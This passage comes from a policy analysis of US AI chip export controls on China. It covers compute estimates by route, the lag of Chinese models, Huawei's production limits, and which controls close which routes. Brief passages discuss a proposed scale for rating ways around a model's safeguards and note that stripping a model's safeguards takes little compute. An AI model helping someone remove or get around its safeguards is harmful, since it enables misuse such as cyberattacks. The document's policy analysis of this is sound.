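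The case for refusing is weakest when an open model can do the same task. Anthropic tested the behavior that led to the June order and found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but if it is right, blocking the behavior in Fable 5 does little to stop attackers and gives people doing ordinary security work a reason to use a model that nobody monitors. Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards. A method scores low on capability gain if weaker, widely available models can already do the same thing.

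## Do controls still hold anyone back when they leak?

The US controls have probably slowed Chinese developers despite the leaks. Chinese companies can use roughly 14 percent of the world's AI computing power, including smuggled and rented chips, and their best models have usually trailed American ones by several months. It is much less clear how much of that lag the controls caused. China's own chip industry also weakens the controls' effect over time, although Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

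### How much computing power do Chinese developers have?

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips on each route in April 2026, measured in H100-equivalents.

| Route | Central estimate | 90 percent range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from American companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Company sales |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Simulation from known cases |
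| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Simulation from known projects |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Nvidia's H20s make up nearly half of the legal purchases by this measure. It understates how useful they are for serving users, because they have a lot of memory bandwidth for their computing speed.

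ChinaTalk gets the 14 percent by dividing the total by about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. The 14 and 10 percent figures are compatible because Epoch AI counts where chips end up, and without rented chips ChinaTalk's total falls to 1.8 million, or 9 percent.

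The rental figure is the least certain. The largest rentals with a published chip count total about 61,000 chips, or roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents. Most of the remaining 900,000 depends on guesses about ByteDance's business with Oracle, other large projects and undiscovered deals. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* narrows the amount only to between 670,000 and 9 million. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

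A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, started from what the chips do. It estimated that serving Chinese AI users takes 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, which means about 431,000 installed, since chips sit idle for part of the day. Training adds 128,000. The article then assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has acquired are working at any moment:

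(431,000 + 128,000) ÷ 0.2 ≈ 2.8 million

The match with the chip count is weaker evidence than it seems because it depends on the 20 percent assumption. At 10 percent the estimate would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million. The assumption also implies that four-fifths of China's chips are idle, in transit or awaiting installation, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage.

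OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and many smaller developers share China's 2.8 million with video feeds and surveillance systems, so probably no Chinese developer has nearly as much computing power as OpenAI. The gap between individual data centers is even wider. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee.

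Combining these estimates can easily count the same chips twice, because researchers sort chips by location, by owner or by user. A chip that Oracle owns in Malaysia and rents to ByteDance is Malaysian by location, American by owner and Chinese by user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves smuggled and rented chips out of its totals for China. An analyst who adds the rented chips to China's total also has to subtract them from the American companies' total.

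Megaspeed's missing chips could likewise appear in one estimate as smuggled into China and in another as available for rent in Southeast Asia. Competing estimates of the same route are alternatives, so they can't be added together. Using Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents instead of ChinaTalk's 452,000 raises the overall total to about 3 million.

### Signs of a shortage

The most direct testimony comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who spoke to investors in 2026. A transcript leaked in July, and the Chinese business site Huxiu published it as *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026). Liang puts DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 Nvidia H-series equivalents, an order of magnitude below the American leaders. He says DeepSeek has not found the point where larger models stop improving, because it lacks the chips to get there. He also attributes part of the talent gap to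 chips, since researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments.

Another set of excerpts, ifeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), puts DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind with a twentieth of the computing power. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) puts the gap at 6 to 18 months.

DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, which speech recognition software produced, and Huxiu warns that the numbers may contain errors. But the transcript is probably genuine in outline, because DeepSeek suspended a funding round after the remarks spread (Stanciuc 2026, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*). Liang was trying to raise money at the time, so he had some reason to blame a problem that money can help solve.

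Companies' behaviour also suggests that controls still hold them back. Buyers in China pay a mark-up for smuggled chips, and firms that rent abroad put up with queues and other inconveniences, which they would have little reason to do if they had enough chips at home. Moonshot and Z.ai have both run late with their next large models. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

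### How far behind are Chinese models?

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months, according to Epoch AI's index. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI used a method from school testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together. On its scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were 3^(460/200), or about 12.5 times, as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

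DeepSeek's own results made DeepSeek V4 look only two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI is part of the government that imposed the controls, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

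This also helps explain the much smaller gaps in headlines. Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall at 6 percent in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. Stanford's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" in the spring, when the best American model led by 2.7 percent, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). A gap of a few percentage points on tests where the best models score close to the maximum can mean a lag of many months on harder work.

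Still, Chinese models caught up somewhat in the first half of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). Through most of 2025, open models had lagged by six to ten months. Kimi K3 then came third on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

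### Strong models from fewer chips

Chinese developers have found ways to need less computing power. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, works through the example of LongCat 2.0, a model from the food delivery company Meituan. It has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. A common rule of thumb multiplies the parameters in use by the number of training tokens and by six:

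6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

Using every parameter for every token would have taken 33 times as much compute. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3 took a little over twice as much compute as LongCat, assuming Moonshot used a similar amount of data.

These figures cover only the final training run, which may use a fifth or less of the computing power that goes into a model. The rest goes to experiments, failed attempts and later stages of training. American developers can adopt the same techniques, and they have more chips to use them on. Efficiency lets a Chinese developer build a good model with few chips, but it doesn't necessarily close the gap with American developers.

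### What would have happened without the controls?

Chinese developers might trail American ones even without the controls, so a lag doesn't prove that the controls work. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, so they would have less to spend even if they could buy chips freely. American companies have built every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023, even though European developers could buy Nvidia's chips throughout that time.

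Chinese engineers might have built better models with more chips, so the strength of their models doesn't prove that the controls fail. The change in the lag over time is also weak evidence of whether they work. Until October 2023, Chinese firms could buy the H800, which was about as fast as an H100 but had slower connections to other chips. Chips also last for years, so the full effect of the controls would show up only gradually, while distillation and better engineering were shrinking the lag.

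The effect of removing controls can be estimated roughly for chips, but not for models. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, the country would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so the shipment would roughly double ChinaTalk's total for all routes. It is unclear whether Beijing would let companies buy that many.

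### High leakage with a real loss

The leakage rate counts units of computing power, but some units are much more useful for training than others. Suppose that without the controls, Chinese developers would use 100 units: 60 spread over many sites to serve users and 40 in one large cluster to train a new model. The controls cut off all 100.

A developer can serve users from almost anywhere, so 55 of the 60 units return as Chinese-made chips and small leases. Of the 40 training units, 30 return, but in three separate clusters of 10. Leakage is 85 percent, but a training run that would have taken three months on 40 units takes a year on 10. If the developer could link the three clusters perfectly, the run would take four months. In practice, links between distant sites are slow, so the delay is between one and nine months.

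Chip quality has a similar effect. Nvidia's GB300 is rated at about 5 times the speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Cunningham estimates that it does 8 to 10 times as much work in large training runs, because Huawei's clusters lose more time to communication and failures. Each unit of Huawei's rated computing power therefore does only 50 to 63 percent as much training work as a unit of Nvidia's. If the same holds for all Chinese-made chips, the 904,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count would amount to between 450,000 and 570,000 for training.

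Cunningham also estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for the final training run of a model like Kimi K3, while 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory do it in 5. A company could tolerate a six-week delay, but if the final run is a fifth of the total work, the whole program would take about 245 days on Huawei's chips and 25 on Nvidia's, so a developer with Nvidia's chips could try many more ideas in a year.

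### Chinese-made chips

Companies can also get around the controls by switching to Chinese-made chips, which keeps them within the chip layer. This is the slowest route, because it requires designing the chips, equipping factories and rewriting software. It may also be the most durable, because it involves no lease or cross-border shipment that the US government could stop.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as ChinaTalk counted for all Chinese-made chips in April. But Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100-equivalents, more than the leading chip designers had sold worldwide up to then. China's share of the world's computing power could therefore fall while its production nearly doubles.

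Each chip is also weak. The Ascend 950DT does 8-bit arithmetic at about half the speed of the H100, which came out in 2022. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, fits roughly half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, which makes Nvidia's, because US and allied controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC takes three months for similar chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

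Memory is the tighter limit for now. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* expected SMIC to have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, three times what its baseline forecast for Huawei required. What Huawei lacks is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. By Epoch AI's estimate, the 1.5 million chips for 2026 divide as follows:

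- 750,000 use slower memory, which restricts what they do well;
- 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled;
- 240,000 use HBM made in China.

About a third of Huawei's output depends on foreign parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its production could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers provide would raise that to about 11 percent.

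Other Chinese designers face the same bottlenecks. Cambricon wants to make 500,000 chips in 2026, but it competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and also needs scarce memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Some of Cambricon's growth may come from wafers that Huawei would otherwise have used.

The software has improved more quickly. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, Huawei's own engineers could not complete a run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's. Meituan has since reported training LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds the account technically plausible and estimates that the run took about 33 days. LongCat performs at about the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the frontier.

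### Would Beijing have done this anyway?

In January 2026 Washington made it easier to get a license to export the H200 to China. The chip is much better than most of what Huawei makes. Chinese customs officials blocked imports at first, according to TIME. Beijing later approved some, but Nvidia had delivered no H200s there by the end of May. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company's share of the Chinese market has "dropped to zero".

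The companies themselves probably wanted the chips, despite the apparent weak demand, since ByteDance was arranging to rent even better ones in Malaysia at the time. The reluctance came from the government, which Tan notes has required technology companies to use more Chinese chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* adds that Beijing can approve imports selectively or tie them to purchases of Chinese alternatives. It concludes that selling H200s eases China's shortage in the short term without changing its drive to make its own chips.

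Beijing now favors Chinese chips even when American ones are available. This is good evidence of what lifting US controls would achieve today, but weaker evidence of what Beijing would have done without them. Years of restrictions, starting with the blacklisting of Huawei in 2019, gave China a reason to distrust American suppliers. China was developing its own chips before the AI boom, so some of the effort would have happened anyway, though nobody can say how much.

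Limits on finished chips send customers to Huawei, while limits on chipmaking equipment and memory keep Huawei from meeting that demand. The think tank IFP argues that Beijing would create demand for Chinese chips even without the chip limits, and that the equipment controls are what hold production down. If IFP is right, the controls as a whole may have reduced the number of AI chips China makes, even though they made those chips easier to sell.

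### Are leaky controls worthwhile?

ChinaTalk writes that renting chips in Southeast Asia is "effectively rendering export controls on such chips impotent". Its best evidence is its own estimate that rented chips provide more computing power than any other route. But it recommends better monitoring of cloud companies, so its complaint is mainly about the rental gap. Cunningham argues more broadly that the controls may increasingly influence how Chinese developers design models and clusters rather than whether they can build them. Kimi K3 is a strong example, though Moonshot reportedly relied on Nvidia chips abroad to develop it.

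Others argue that even partial controls delay China. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that limited access to advanced chips "has been the primary constraint on China's AI progress". CFR and IFP also want to keep the controls, and their strongest evidence is Huawei's small output. Their claim that China is short of chips is well supported, but the length of the delay is harder to establish. Chinese models trail American ones by only about four to eight months on most recent measures, and some of that gap would exist without the controls. A delay of a few months may matter a great deal if Washington or American developers use it, for example to fix security weaknesses before Chinese models can exploit them, but otherwise it may not matter much.

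A third group accepts that the controls hurt China now but expects them to create a stronger competitor. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips starting to run popular models and foresees the center of AI development shifting from America to China. Nvidia argues that selling to foreign developers keeps them dependent on American technology. According to Epoch AI, Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of the computing power that Chinese companies own, not counting smuggled and rented chips. As Chinese developers use Huawei's chips more, they find more faults for Huawei to fix.

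The November 2026 rule gave this process another push. Biren, a Shanghai chip designer, said it had already replaced the affected parts and services with Chinese or in-house ones, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026). Investors were less confident, and shares in Biren and two competitors fell to their lowest levels since the companies went public.

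The controls could slow China now and still help to build a rival later. Through 2028, Chinese chips are unlikely to replace most of what the controls keep out, because of the memory shortage. After that the forecasts are much less certain. Epoch AI calculates that in an optimistic scenario Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 14 to 20 times its output this year but less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028. An early sign will be whether Huawei can keep production up in 2027 without its stockpile of foreign memory.

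## Which combinations of controls close which routes?

The United States now requires licenses for advanced chips and for large foreign rentals, and it applies both rules to any company with a Chinese parent. These controls cover most of the ways a Chinese developer could get enough American chips to train a frontier model. They do very little to stop a hacker from running a downloaded model on one server. Almost none of the controls available to the US government or a model's developer can restrict Chinese-made chips or published model weights.

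### A test for a set of controls

A set of controls stops an activity only if each route the actor can afford has at least one control that works. Suppose a firm can afford to rent chips abroad, buy them through a subsidiary or smuggle them. A license rule covers the rental and a headquarters test covers the subsidiary, but the firm can still smuggle chips. A second rule on rentals would help only if the first one failed.

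The result depends on what the firm needs the chips for. Huawei's chips may be too slow for a developer that wants to match the frontier within months, but good enough for one that only wants to run a chatbot. The same controls could then prevent frontier training without preventing the second developer from running its chatbot.

Most real controls stop only some of the activity on a route, so using two on the same route can help. Suppose border checks stop 25 percent of smuggled chips, and location checks later expose 80 percent of the rest. Then 15 percent of the chips stay in use undetected (0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15). This assumes the two checks fail independently for each chip. A smuggler who learns to defeat the location check on one chip can probably defeat it on all of them, in which case 75 percent stay in use undetected.

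### Seven routes, seven controls

The tables below show what each control does to each route. "Narrowed" means the control makes the route smaller, costlier or easier to see.

| Route | Chip licenses | Remote-access licenses | Headquarters test | Chip location checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent abroad | Narrowed: operators in some countries need a license | Narrowed: large leases need a license, small ones don't | Narrowed: brings subsidiaries under the rental rule | Untouched: the chip is where it should be |
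| Rent in the US | Untouched: nobody exports a chip | Untouched: the rule covers foreign data centers | Untouched: there is no license rule to attach it to | Untouched: the chip is where it should be |
| Buy through a subsidiary | Narrowed: some countries require a license for every buyer | Narrowed: covers large clusters that the parent uses | Closed: the parent's location decides | Untouched: the chips can stay abroad |
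| Smuggle | Narrowed: smugglers risk prosecution and charge more | Untouched: the buyer isn't renting | Untouched: a front company hides the buyer | Narrowed: exposes chips that have moved |
| Buy Chinese chips | Untouched: the seller is Chinese | Untouched: no American chips are involved | Untouched: the seller doesn't apply it | Untouched: Chinese chipmakers needn't install them |
| Distill | Narrowed: the new model still needs chips | Narrowed: the new model still needs chips | Narrowed: limits chips for subsidiaries too | Untouched: no chip has to move |
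| Self-host | Untouched: small models run on ordinary computers | Untouched: one server is far below the threshold | Untouched: downloads don't depend on ownership | Untouched: no chip has to move |

| Route | Know-your-customer checks with reporting | Provider identity checks | Protection of unreleased weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent abroad | Narrowed: reveals large runs where the law applies | Untouched: no model provider is involved | Untouched: the firm trains its own model |
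| Rent in the US | Narrowed: reveals customers and large runs | Untouched: no model provider is involved | Untouched: the firm trains its own model |
| Buy through a subsidiary | Untouched: the firm has no cloud provider | Untouched: no model provider is involved | Untouched: the firm trains its own model |
| Smuggle | Untouched: the firm has no cloud provider | Untouched: no model provider is involved | Untouched: the firm trains its own model |
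| Buy Chinese chips | Untouched: Chinese clouds don't report to Washington | Untouched: no model provider is involved | Untouched: the firm trains its own model |
| Distill | Untouched: the requests go to a model provider | Narrowed: fake accounts and resellers get through | Untouched: the model's answers are enough |
| Self-host | Narrowed: identifies users who rent a server | Untouched: the user needs no account with the developer | Narrowed: protects private models only |

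*The tables assume that governments and companies enforce each control. The cloud company carries out know-your-customer checks, while the company that offers a model carries out provider identity checks. Several of the controls are only proposals.*

Only one cell is marked "closed", and that rating depends on the subsidiary being honest about its parent. The only control on renting computing power in the United States is the customer check that the US government proposed in 2024 and apparently never finalized. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS also require a license for these rentals.

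None of the seven controls affects the purchase of Chinese chips. The limits on chipmaking equipment and memory do, by holding down production.

### Stopping frontier training

Restricting a route without closing it can be enough to stop frontier training. A developer needs thousands of chips working together, so leasing 300 chips or smuggling a suitcase of them doesn't replace a cluster of 36,000.

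This goal requires chip licenses, the headquarters test and remote-access licenses. It also requires a rule for data centers inside the United States, location checks against smuggling, and identity checks at model providers to make distillation harder. Controls on equipment and memory must continue, or Chinese chips will gradually replace the American ones.

Even perfectly enforced controls would work slowly, because Chinese companies could keep running the chips they already have. ChinaTalk's April count included about 1.8 million H100-equivalents that these companies had bought, smuggled or made. They rent about a million more abroad, 36 percent of the total, and only those depend on a supplier who can cut them off. Otherwise, controls mainly affect how many newer chips the companies can add.

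Chinese chip production also limits what perfect enforcement could achieve. A developer with access to enough of Huawei's chips could still train a large model, though more slowly. The full combination would therefore probably delay frontier training in China for some years without ending it.

### Seeing large training runs

A government that wants to know about large training runs needs different controls. A ban can make those runs harder to detect, because a developer who would have rented computing openly, leaving billing records, may instead smuggle chips and try to leave none.

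This goal would require every country with large data centers to make cloud companies check their customers and submit reports. Firms that own their chips would also have to report. To find firms that fail to report, Aarne and Petrie propose a registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centers, backed by intelligence agencies that look for violations.

Some of the monitoring tools already exist. Ansari cites software that recognizes AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. If an operator checked 1,000 large jobs, 100 of them AI training, and the software were right 95 percent of the time about both kinds, it would flag 95 training runs and 45 other jobs, so about a third of the flags would be wrong. Researchers have not systematically tested such software on customers who disguise their work, and its accuracy falls when a developer splits a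 run between providers.

Chip licenses contribute little here except a record of where chips went. The headquarters test is too narrow, since a dangerous training run could belong to a company from any country. Regulating Chinese data centers that use Chinese chips would require Beijing's cooperation. Infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data center, but they don't show what it is computing. Beijing may be less willing to admit inspectors while Washington is trying to deny China the same chips.

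### Preventing small-scale misuse

The chip and rental controls do almost nothing to stop someone from getting AI help with a cyberattack. Aarne and Petrie think even the ambitious system they propose could exempt consumer graphics chips.

The useful controls are at the model, where the provider can check who its customers are, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. The provider also has to keep its private weights from being stolen, and controls against theft can tolerate far fewer failures than controls on illegal training. Someone training a frontier model illegally needs thousands of chips to escape the rules, while according to Aarne and Petrie, someone who wants to extract a finished model may need to compromise only one device.

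Once a developer publishes the weights, most of this protection is gone. The remaining options are outside the AI supply chain, such as prosecuting attackers and fixing the weaknesses they exploit. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change.

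### A chip license with conditions for renters

The H200 rule of January 2026 shows how a government can join several layers in a single license. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. An exporter who wants case-by-case review has to meet conditions at three layers, which BIS sets out in the rule:

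- **Chips.** China may receive at most half as much computing power, in a given chip model, as customers in the United States have received. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, and the exports must not delay American orders.
- **Computing power.** The buyer has to screen its users and keep out military and blacklisted ones. The exporter gives BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
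- **Weights.** A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on models trained on the chips to users missing from the license, unless BIS agrees.

The volume limit could matter a great deal. In a Council on Foreign Relations scenario, three million H200s are exported to China, which the limit would allow only if American customers had received six million.

Read literally, the condition on weights seems to require a Chinese cloud company to get permission before publishing the weights of a model it trained on licensed H200s, because anyone could download them, including people the license doesn't name. But the condition applies only to buyers that rent out computing power, so a developer that uses all its chips itself could apparently publish its models without permission.

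Enforcement depends mostly on the promises made in the certifications. BIS says it will check them by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but American officials can't easily watch who logs in to a server in Shanghai. If they discovered a violation, they could refuse the next license, but the chips already delivered would keep working.

The rule also treats the same company differently depending on where the chip is sent. An H200 for Alibaba in China can get case-by-case review, but one for Alibaba's subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, as does a chip that reaches China from a third country. One possible reason is that the laboratory tests must take place in the United States before export. The result is still odd, because the US government could track a chip in Malaysia more easily than one in China.

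### The worldwide system that never started

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader. It would have required a license to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any user in any country. BIS would have judged applications by destination, the amount of computing power or the model's ability, and the security measures the recipient promised.

BIS controlled chips and model weights together because each offers a way around a control on the other. A country that can't steal a model can train one if it has a large cluster, and a country without a large cluster can still use a stolen model. BIS also considered weights more valuable to a thief than code, since developers often publish their models' designs or others can work them out.

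A worldwide license requirement would have covered a great many ordinary sales, so the rule included many exceptions. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists new exceptions for chip manufacturing and for small amounts of computing power, along with two kinds of advance approval for data centers. According to Gomes, the rule also set cumulative limits on computing power for individual companies and countries, and license applications for some destinations would have had a presumption of approval.

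As written, this combination would have covered more routes than any other US rule so far. It did not restrict published weights or distillation through a provider's ordinary service. It would also have done little about Chinese chips, and might have made them more attractive to countries with low limits.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to Kharon, BIS said the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The formal repeal in November 2026 left in place the worldwide reach of the rule that lets BIS control certain foreign-made chips, Morrison Foerster notes.

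### Checking where a chip is

A license says where a chip may go, and a location check would show whether it is still there. The simplest proposal uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be at most this far away:

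300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometers

A chip in Johor could easily answer a server in Singapore in that time, but a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. Relaying the messages through a computer in Johor wouldn't help, because the signal would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back. The smuggler would need to copy the secret key out of the chip or leave the chip's security hardware behind.

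A slow answer is much weaker evidence than a fast one, since the network may just be busy. Using several servers and repeating the tests reduces this problem. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Nvidia's H100 already has security hardware that could sign the answers, so the first version might need only new software.

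Someone also has to decide what to do when a chip stops responding. The mildest option is to inspect the data center and withhold its next delivery. A stronger one is to build chips that slow down or stop if their location can't be verified. Ansari calls this remote control politically speculative, because many governments would object to a foreign power being able to switch off their data centers.

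Location checks and remote-access licenses work well together because each covers a route the other misses. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen fails a location check, even if nobody is renting it and a remote-access license therefore doesn't apply. A chip in Johor passes the check even if ByteDance is using it from Beijing, so the operator's customer records matter for enforcing the license. Neither control affects Chinese chips, and older American chips without suitable security hardware would need some other kind of inspection.

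### When definitions don't match

Combining controls on different layers can create new gaps if the rules use different definitions. A hypothetical company based in Singapore might be 40 percent owned by a Chinese investor and 60 percent owned by Singaporeans. The 2024 proposal for cloud customers would have required a provider to verify the investor's identity, because it covered owners of at least 25 percent. Anthropic's ban applies only above 50 percent, so the company could use Claude. It would probably also pass the headquarters test, since it has no Chinese parent. A rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies would have added another ownership test, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it about six weeks after publishing it.

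Mismatched thresholds cause similar trouble. A 2023 US order, revoked in January 2025, required reports about clusters with fast enough networks that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At 8 bits per operation, that is about 50,000 H100s. The remote-access rule starts at about 760 H100s. If both were in force, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could be large enough to need a license for Chinese customers but too small to require a report. That may be reasonable if the two rules serve different goals, but a regulator who expected the reports to help enforce the licenses would miss most of the relevant data centers.

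The EU instead counts the total number of operations used to train a model. A developer renting computing power just below the US threshold could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a little over six months. The model would then be in the EU's most heavily regulated class, even though the developer had needed no US license for the computing power.

Training thresholds also go out of date. Ansari writes that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, or grown tenfold in about 20 months. A fixed threshold therefore soon covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. Better methods also let developers reach a given ability with less computing power, so a model below the threshold can be as capable as an older one above it.

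Developers can also stay below a threshold in four ways that Ansari cites from Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger model (as in distillation), enlarging a model after its initial training, and using more computing power when the model answers questions. Suppose a company publishes a model that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and another company improves it with 2 × 10²⁴ more. The total is above the EU's threshold, but neither company crossed it alone, so a rule has to specify whose operations count.

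No training threshold is low enough to cover all misuse. Gomes points out that removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing power that it falls below any reasonable definition of a significant modification. Ball prefers to regulate the companies that build frontier models, partly because many thresholds would have missed the first reasoning models. Regulating companies works for a large developer with many models, but less well for an anonymous user who modifies a model at home.

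Rules that depend on each other can also fail together. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters test for chip sales from one section of the export regulations to another. That is why BIS's decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule left companies unsure about the older test until the guidance of May 2026. Lawyers saw the guidance as a clarification, though Beijing criticized it, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

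### What it costs to join the layers

BIS has limited staff, and each new condition gives them more to verify. The agency expected the H200 rule alone to bring about 100 more applications a year. The remote-access rule could bring many more, since most foreign operators in five countries now need a license even to serve local customers. Reviewing harmless Malaysian orders leaves officials less time to look for front companies.

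The usual answer is to approve trustworthy data centers in advance and let private companies do more of the checking, as the H200 rule does with its laboratories. A laboratory can confirm a chip's speed quite reliably, but a Chinese cloud company has much less reason to screen its own customers thoroughly on behalf of the US government.

Ordinary customers face delays, paperwork and sometimes a refusal. BIS estimates that the paperwork for an export application takes about 30 minutes, which looks far too low for an H200 application that needs supply figures, security plans and a list of foreign users. Thresholds spare small customers most of this burden. Egan and Heim, whom Ansari cites, suggest that cloud companies count the hours each customer uses on AI chips and look more closely only when the total approaches a limit, so a university with eight chips would not be affected.

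This method is also fairly good for privacy, because the provider doesn't read the customer's data or code. A location check reveals even less. Identity checks at model providers are more intrusive, since the provider can connect a name with questions about an illness or a legal problem. But a regulator who learns only how many chips a customer used can't tell whether they ran a language model or a weather forecast, so better privacy usually means more false alarms or more missed cases.

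Cloud companies warned in 2024 that strict checks would send customers to foreign providers, where American officials would see less. This is a strong objection to a rule that covers only American providers, but a weaker one to a rule that covers American chips wherever they are, because a customer who moves from Amazon to a Malaysian company with Nvidia chips remains within reach of US law. The November 2026 rule covers large Chinese customers in this way, but it doesn't require foreign providers to report on anyone else.

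Host countries may resent Washington's reach. Complaints about second-tier status helped to end the Diffusion Rule, and the remote-access rule again singles out five countries and threatens penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. But Washington needs host governments to inspect data centers and prosecute smugglers. It could offer to share the results of location checks with them, or give them a say in whether a chip is switched off. Either would make the system more acceptable but slower to act.

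Finally, controls may push buyers toward Chinese suppliers. Switching at scale is hard for now because Huawei's output is small and Chinese companies want most of it, but the risk will grow if China solves its memory shortage. Some of the strongest proposed controls may therefore arrive too late. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count their own operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If work began now, they would be common between about 2032 and 2034, when American chips may be much easier to replace.

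### Closing every route or supervising one

Given these drawbacks, a government may do better to leave one route open and watch it. Gomes, for example, suggests subsidizing access to monitored cloud computing.

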